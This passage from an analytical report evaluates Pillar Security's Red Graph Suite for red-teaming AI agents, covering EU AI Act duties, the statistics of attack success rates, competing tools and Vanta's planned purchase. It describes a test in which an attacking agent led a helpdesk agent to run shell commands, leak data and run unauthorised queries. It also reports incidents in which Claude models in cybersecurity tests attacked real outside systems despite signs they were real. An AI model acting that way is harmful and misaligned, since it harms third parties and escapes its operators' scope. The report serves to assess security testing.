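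The manual has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Pillar's descriptions match most of them closely. They cover persistence, or keeping a foothold after the first attack, the least. The RedGraph product page does not list tests for the planted memories that Fogel warns about.

**Reproducible findings and measurable outcomes.** Pillar promises transcripts and reproduction steps, which the manual's emphasis on reproducibility calls for. Pillar does not promise success rates on the RedGraph product page, but Sarig says Red Graph Suite, the August 2026 version, calculates them.

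The manual emphasises ethical testing, but Pillar's product page advertises attacks on third-party agents and production systems that customers "don't own or control" without mentioning the owner's permission. A company that rents a chatbot from a supplier may not have the right to attack it, and an attack on a shared service could affect the supplier's other customers. A buyer should get the supplier's written consent before testing.

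The more detailed guidance from OWASP AI Exchange partly supports Pillar's method. It recommends tailoring attacks to the application and checking for effects beyond the reply, such as changed records. But it advises testers to send attacks through the system's own API, so that production filters are included in the test, and does not require a browser.

OWASP AI Exchange also recommends bypassing the model and sending forged tool calls straight to the software that controls access. If the software accepts a forged refund call, only the model's refusals were protecting the money. A tester working through a chat page cannot run this check, so RedGraph's customers would still need conventional security testing of the tools.

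### The EU AI Act

Sarig gave regulation as one of three reasons why one-off red teaming was no longer enough. In the 6 August 2026 post launching Red Graph Suite, he wrote that the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems "apply from August 2, 2026" and require evidence of resilience to attack.

The date was wrong. Pillar had reason to know this, because in May Fogel had reported a provisional agreement to postpone the duties, noting that lawmakers still had to adopt it. They did so before Sarig's post. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the change on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval on 29 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The EU published the law on 24 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, it entered into force on 27 July, which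 was ten days before Pillar's launch. As of late October, Pillar had not corrected the post.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, which the Act lists in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. The EU attributed the postponement to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing compliance.

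These duties may not apply to many of the agents in Pillar's examples. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, so it would not normally cover a shopping assistant or IT helpdesk agent.

Sarig describes the duty itself more accurately. Article 15 of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Prompt injection fits that description well. The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, against threats such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It does not mention red teaming or prescribe any form of proof. Other parts of the Act require providers to document their testing, and a red-team report could be part of the evidence they need.

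Article 15 also supports Sarig's broader point about retesting, since it requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life. A report on last spring's version is weak evidence about a system that has since gained new tools. Under the new regulation, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally comes under them only if its design changes significantly after that date, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that records each release will find it easier to show whether its system has changed that much.

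The Act does explicitly require adversarial testing in Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025. According to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must carry out and document such tests. This duty falls on the companies that make the most powerful models, and not normally on a shop that builds a support agent on one of them.

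## Red Graph Suite, its evidence and its competitors, 2026

Pillar launched Red Graph Suite on 6 August 2026. Sarig said the main reason for it was that an AI agent can change even when the application's code doesn't, because someone edits its system prompt or adds a tool, or the supplier updates the model. RedGraph already attacked agents and could repeat its tests. The suite adds a record that lets a customer compare each release of an agent with the previous one.

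### What the suite records

At each release, the suite records the agent's system prompt, tools, knowledge and permissions, and shows what has changed. For example, an online shop might give its support agent a refund tool and, in the same update, delete an instruction to check with staff before changing an address. If the comparison picks up both changes, the security team knows what to test next.

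The comparison is only as accurate as the two maps it uses. Samson's mapping program, which also works from outside, found a Gmail reply tool in 45% of its runs. At that rate, two scans of an unchanged agent would disagree about the tool roughly half the time (2 × 0.45 × 0.55), and the customer would wrongly see it appear or vanish. Sarig gives no comparable figure for Pillar's reconnaissance.

Customers who buy the rest of Pillar's platform may get more consistent maps. Karliner and Sarig (2026) wrote in *Pillar Security Named as a 2026 Gartner® Cool Vendor* that Pillar builds an inventory from source code, build systems and staff computers, and feeds it into RedGraph. The inventory could reveal connections that a black-box test would miss, but the customer has to give Pillar much more than a web address.

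The suite also calculates an attack success rate for each attack objective (a specific harmful result, such as running a command on the host) at each release. It then gives the objective one of four labels. Sarig doesn't define them, but the natural reading is:

- **Stable:** the result is much the same as before.
- **Newly found:** an attack has worked for the first time.
- **Hardened:** an attack that used to work now fails.
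- **Regressed:** a defence that used to hold has stopped working.

On this reading "stable" doesn't mean safe, because an objective that the attacker achieves every time is stable too.

Each finding comes with a video of the attack, the full conversation and a step-by-step log of what the agent did. The log is the most valuable, since an agent's reply may not match its actions, but Sarig doesn't explain how a product that works through the chat page gets the log. It is strong evidence if the customer supplies records from the agent's server, but if the software pieces it together from what the page displays, an agent that falsely reports running a command could produce a false finding. A tester can rule this out by looking for a trace of the command outside the conversation.

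### The helpdesk test

Pillar's main published result for the suite comes from an attack on an AI helpdesk agent that handles IT tickets. The attacking agent logged in and worked through the chat interface. According to Sarig, within minutes it got the helpdesk agent to run shell commands on its host machine, leak internal data through a fetched web page and run database queries it should not have run. The attacking agent achieved 15 of 17 objectives.

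Pillar then ran the same 17 objectives against later releases to see which defences held, which broke and which stopped working after an apparent fix. Sarig writes "six versions in all" in the main text, which implies five later releases, but "six subsequent releases" in the Q&A below it. The repeat runs produced either 85 or 102 further results. Sarig called these results the part that mattered but published none of them.

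He doesn't name the helpdesk agent or its model, describe its guardrails, or make clear whether it was a customer's system, a commercial product or a demonstration Pillar had built. Achieving 15 of 17 objectives would be alarming against a well-defended product but unremarkable against an agent with unrestricted command-line access. He describes only three of the objectives and doesn't identify the two that failed.

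The number of attempts at each objective is also missing, and the labels depend on it. Suppose an attack works on 30% of attempts, and a new release doesn't change that. Five attempts will all fail 17% of the time (0.7^5) and ten will all fail 3% of the time (0.7^10), so a "hardened" label can be due to chance. The last column of the table gives the highest success rate compatible with a run of failures, at 95% confidence.

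| Failures in a row | Chance of this if the attack works 30% of the time | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 14% |
| 59 | Practically zero | 5% |

If all 15 successful objectives in the helpdesk test had a 30% success rate and Pillar made five attempts at each, every objective would have about a 17% chance of failing all five times. Two or three would then look hardened even if the release had changed nothing (15 × 0.17 ≈ 2.5). Most of those would succeed again at the next release, and the software might label them regressed, just as it would if a fix had failed. Real regressions do happen, but a customer can't tell them from chance without knowing the number of attempts.

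Changes in a success rate have the same problem. If an attack works half the time in both of two releases, and a tester makes ten attempts at each, the two counts will differ by at least two successes about half the time, so a drop from 60% to 40% is weak evidence of improvement.

These calculations assume independent attempts. An attacker that learns from its failures would do better on later tries, and one that keeps repeating a bad approach would do worse.

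Reaching the 5% line in the table for all 17 objectives would take about 1,000 multi-turn attacks per release (59 × 17). Few customers would pay for that every week, so it makes sense to concentrate attempts on the most harmful objectives and on those that seem to have changed. The suite could also show the number of attempts beside each label. It might already do so, but Sarig's post doesn't mention it.

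Karliner and Sarig wrote that after a finding becomes a guardrail policy, a retest "proves it's fixed". A few failed attacks can't prove that.

### Customers and analysts

The RedGraph product page has statements from two customers. Maman, Similarweb's security chief, values continuous testing and attack paths that engineers can fix immediately. An unnamed AI security lead at a global accounting and advisory firm says that limited manual tools had held the firm's testers back, and that now, when engineers see the attack path, "there's no debate about severity or priority".

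That last point is believable and useful, because security teams often struggle to persuade developers that a finding is real. But both statements are about RedGraph, and neither mentions comparing releases. They also can't show how much RedGraph misses, since customers rarely learn about weaknesses that a test failed to find.

Gartner, a research firm whose reports influence many corporate software purchases, included Pillar in *Coolest Vendor Innovations in AI Software Security 2026*, dated 1 July. Karliner and Sarig say Gartner highlighted RedGraph's approach to testing, Pillar's guardrails and SAIL. The recognition is evidence that analysts found the idea interesting, but Karliner and Sarig don't mention Gartner testing the software. According to the disclaimer beneath their post, Gartner endorses no vendor and its publications are opinions, not statements of fact.

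Pillar's researchers have a stronger public record than its product. In July 2026 they published a series on escaping the sandboxes of AI coding tools, including Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, according to Pillar Security's list of posts. The series suggests that the company employs people who know how to attack agents, but it doesn't show that the software can do the same work unaided.

None of this is an independent test of Red Graph Suite. Someone other than Pillar would have to run it against an agent with known weaknesses and count the weaknesses it found, those it missed and the false alarms. Pillar could start by publishing the suite's results on AtlasOps, a free hacking exercise for agents that it announced in June 2026. Outsiders could then compare their own tools on the same target, although Pillar designed the exercise and knows the answers.

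### Keeping live attacks in bounds

The helpdesk test also gives customers a reason to worry about the attacking agent itself. If the agent can run commands on a company's server, it may be able to reach other machines from there, including some that belong to suppliers who never agreed to a test.

Attacking agents have already strayed in this way. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems were real and carried on.

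These incidents involved different software and are no evidence that Pillar's product has ever left its target. They do show that instructions about where an attacking agent may go have to be backed by limits outside the model, such as a network rule that blocks every address not on an agreed list. A person also has to be able to stop the test at once. CrowdStrike, a large security company, has announced such a stop control for its customers' agents. According to Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing*, the company's chief executive stressed that the switch works outside the model, where an agent's arguments can't affect it.

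Neither Sarig's launch post nor the RedGraph page describes how Pillar keeps its attackers within scope. Customers can reduce the risk of out-of-scope attacks by testing each release on a separate copy of the application with invented data. This fits one of the suite's stated purposes, catching regressions before they reach production. But the copy needs the same tools and permissions as the real system, or the test may miss the most dangerous attack routes.

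### Competing tools

Dreadnode, which CrowdStrike agreed to buy in November 2026, is one of Pillar's closest commercial rivals. Otto reports that Dreadnode's platform runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents before deployment, ranks the problems it finds by severity, and maps them to OWASP's list for LLM applications and NIST's framework. That number isn't comparable with Pillar's 17 objectives, because a tester might try every method, such as jailbreaking, to achieve the result that a single objective describes.

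PyRIT is a free, open-source toolkit from Microsoft. Its users can inspect how it attacks and how it grades the replies, which Pillar's customers have to take largely on trust. But PyRIT's users do more of the work themselves, including choosing the objectives and connecting the toolkit to the target.

| Tool | Interface | Reconnaissance | Proof | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Graph Suite | The application's own user interface | Maps prompt, tools, knowledge and permissions, and compares releases | Video, action log and conversation | Commercial |
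| Dreadnode | Not specified by Otto | Not specified by Otto | Severity ranking; form of evidence not specified | Commercial |
| PyRIT | API or browser | Mostly left to the user | Conversation records and scores | Open source |
| Agent Interrogator (Samson's program) | Conversation with the agent | Maps abilities and tools | None, because it doesn't attack | Open source |

Red Graph Suite has the fullest list of features here, but its row comes from Pillar's own description. A feature list also doesn't show which tool finds the most weaknesses. A skilled team using PyRIT could well find more weaknesses in an unusual application than an automated product would, but a company without such a team may get nothing from a toolkit.

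These tools are also relevant to Pillar's claim to be first, which a company press release worded as "Industry's First". Browser testing isn't unique to Pillar, and Pillar had already offered continuous testing. Samson's program could already map agents, so the claim rests on combining mapping, path-finding and attack in one commercial product. Pillar may have been first to sell that combination, but it hasn't shown that nobody else sold it earlier, and a buyer in late 2026 has little reason to care who was first.

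### The sale to Vanta

Vanta, based in San Francisco, sells software that helps companies meet security standards and collect the evidence their auditors want. Fortune (2026) put its annual recurring revenue at $300 million in April and its valuation at $4.15 billion.

Vanta's deal to buy Pillar became public on 9 November 2026. The next day, Fairfield (2026) reported in *Vanta Wants ‘Black Belt Ninjas In Security And GRC’* that Vanta had "acquired" Pillar, but Pillar's founders headlined their announcement "Vanta to Acquire Pillar Security", which suggests that the companies had agreed on a sale but not completed it. The stated plan is to use Pillar's guardrails and adversarial testing to turn AI governance policies into limits on what agents can do. Fairfield doesn't give a price or closing date, or say whether Red Graph Suite will remain a separate product.

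Pillar was one of many small AI security companies to find a buyer. Palo Alto Networks (2025) agreed to buy Protect AI in April 2025, and Coker (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, reported that the company confirmed another AI security purchase in September 2026. By June, Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, had described the move to bring AI tools in-house as a theme of the year's deals. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reported in August that Anaconda, which supplies software to data scientists, had bought Enkrypt AI.

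CrowdStrike announced its two purchases a week before Vanta's. Otto cites Wall Street Journal reports of $95 million for Dreadnode and $400 million for Fiddler, which monitors agents and records their decisions. The Jerusalem Post's *Huge exit* put the software company F5's purchase of Zenity, which secures and monitors agents, at roughly $900 million. Buyers seem to have paid more for monitoring than for red teaming, though the companies may also have differed in size and sales.

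Demand helps explain the rush. Karliner and Sarig cite a Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would rise in 2026 from $25.9 billion to $51.3 billion. Large vendors can add testing to products their customers already use, which makes it harder for a small company to sell testing alone.

Vanta is an unusual buyer in this group because its main business is compliance, which could make Pillar's findings more useful. For example, if a company's policy forbids its support agent to reveal one customer's orders to another, Vanta could store the policy, Pillar's guardrail could enforce it, and Red Graph Suite could test it with attacks at every release and save the results for the auditor. Vanta has more than 20,000 customers, according to Fairfield, so the sale could also bring red teaming to many companies that would never have hired specialists. In 2025, Vanta similarly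 added autonomous penetration testing for startups through a partnership with XBOW, according to an announcement carried by SecuritySenses.

The danger is that a red team is paid to find weaknesses, while a compliance customer usually wants to pass an audit quickly. Vanta could come under pressure to offer short tests that produce reassuring "hardened" labels, and an auditor with no training in AI might accept those labels. Nothing public shows that Vanta plans this, and a serious customer could use the same software to test much harder. Outside auditors also provide a check, but only if they can see how thorough a test was. Vanta could help them by showing the number of attempts beside every label and listing any untested objectives.
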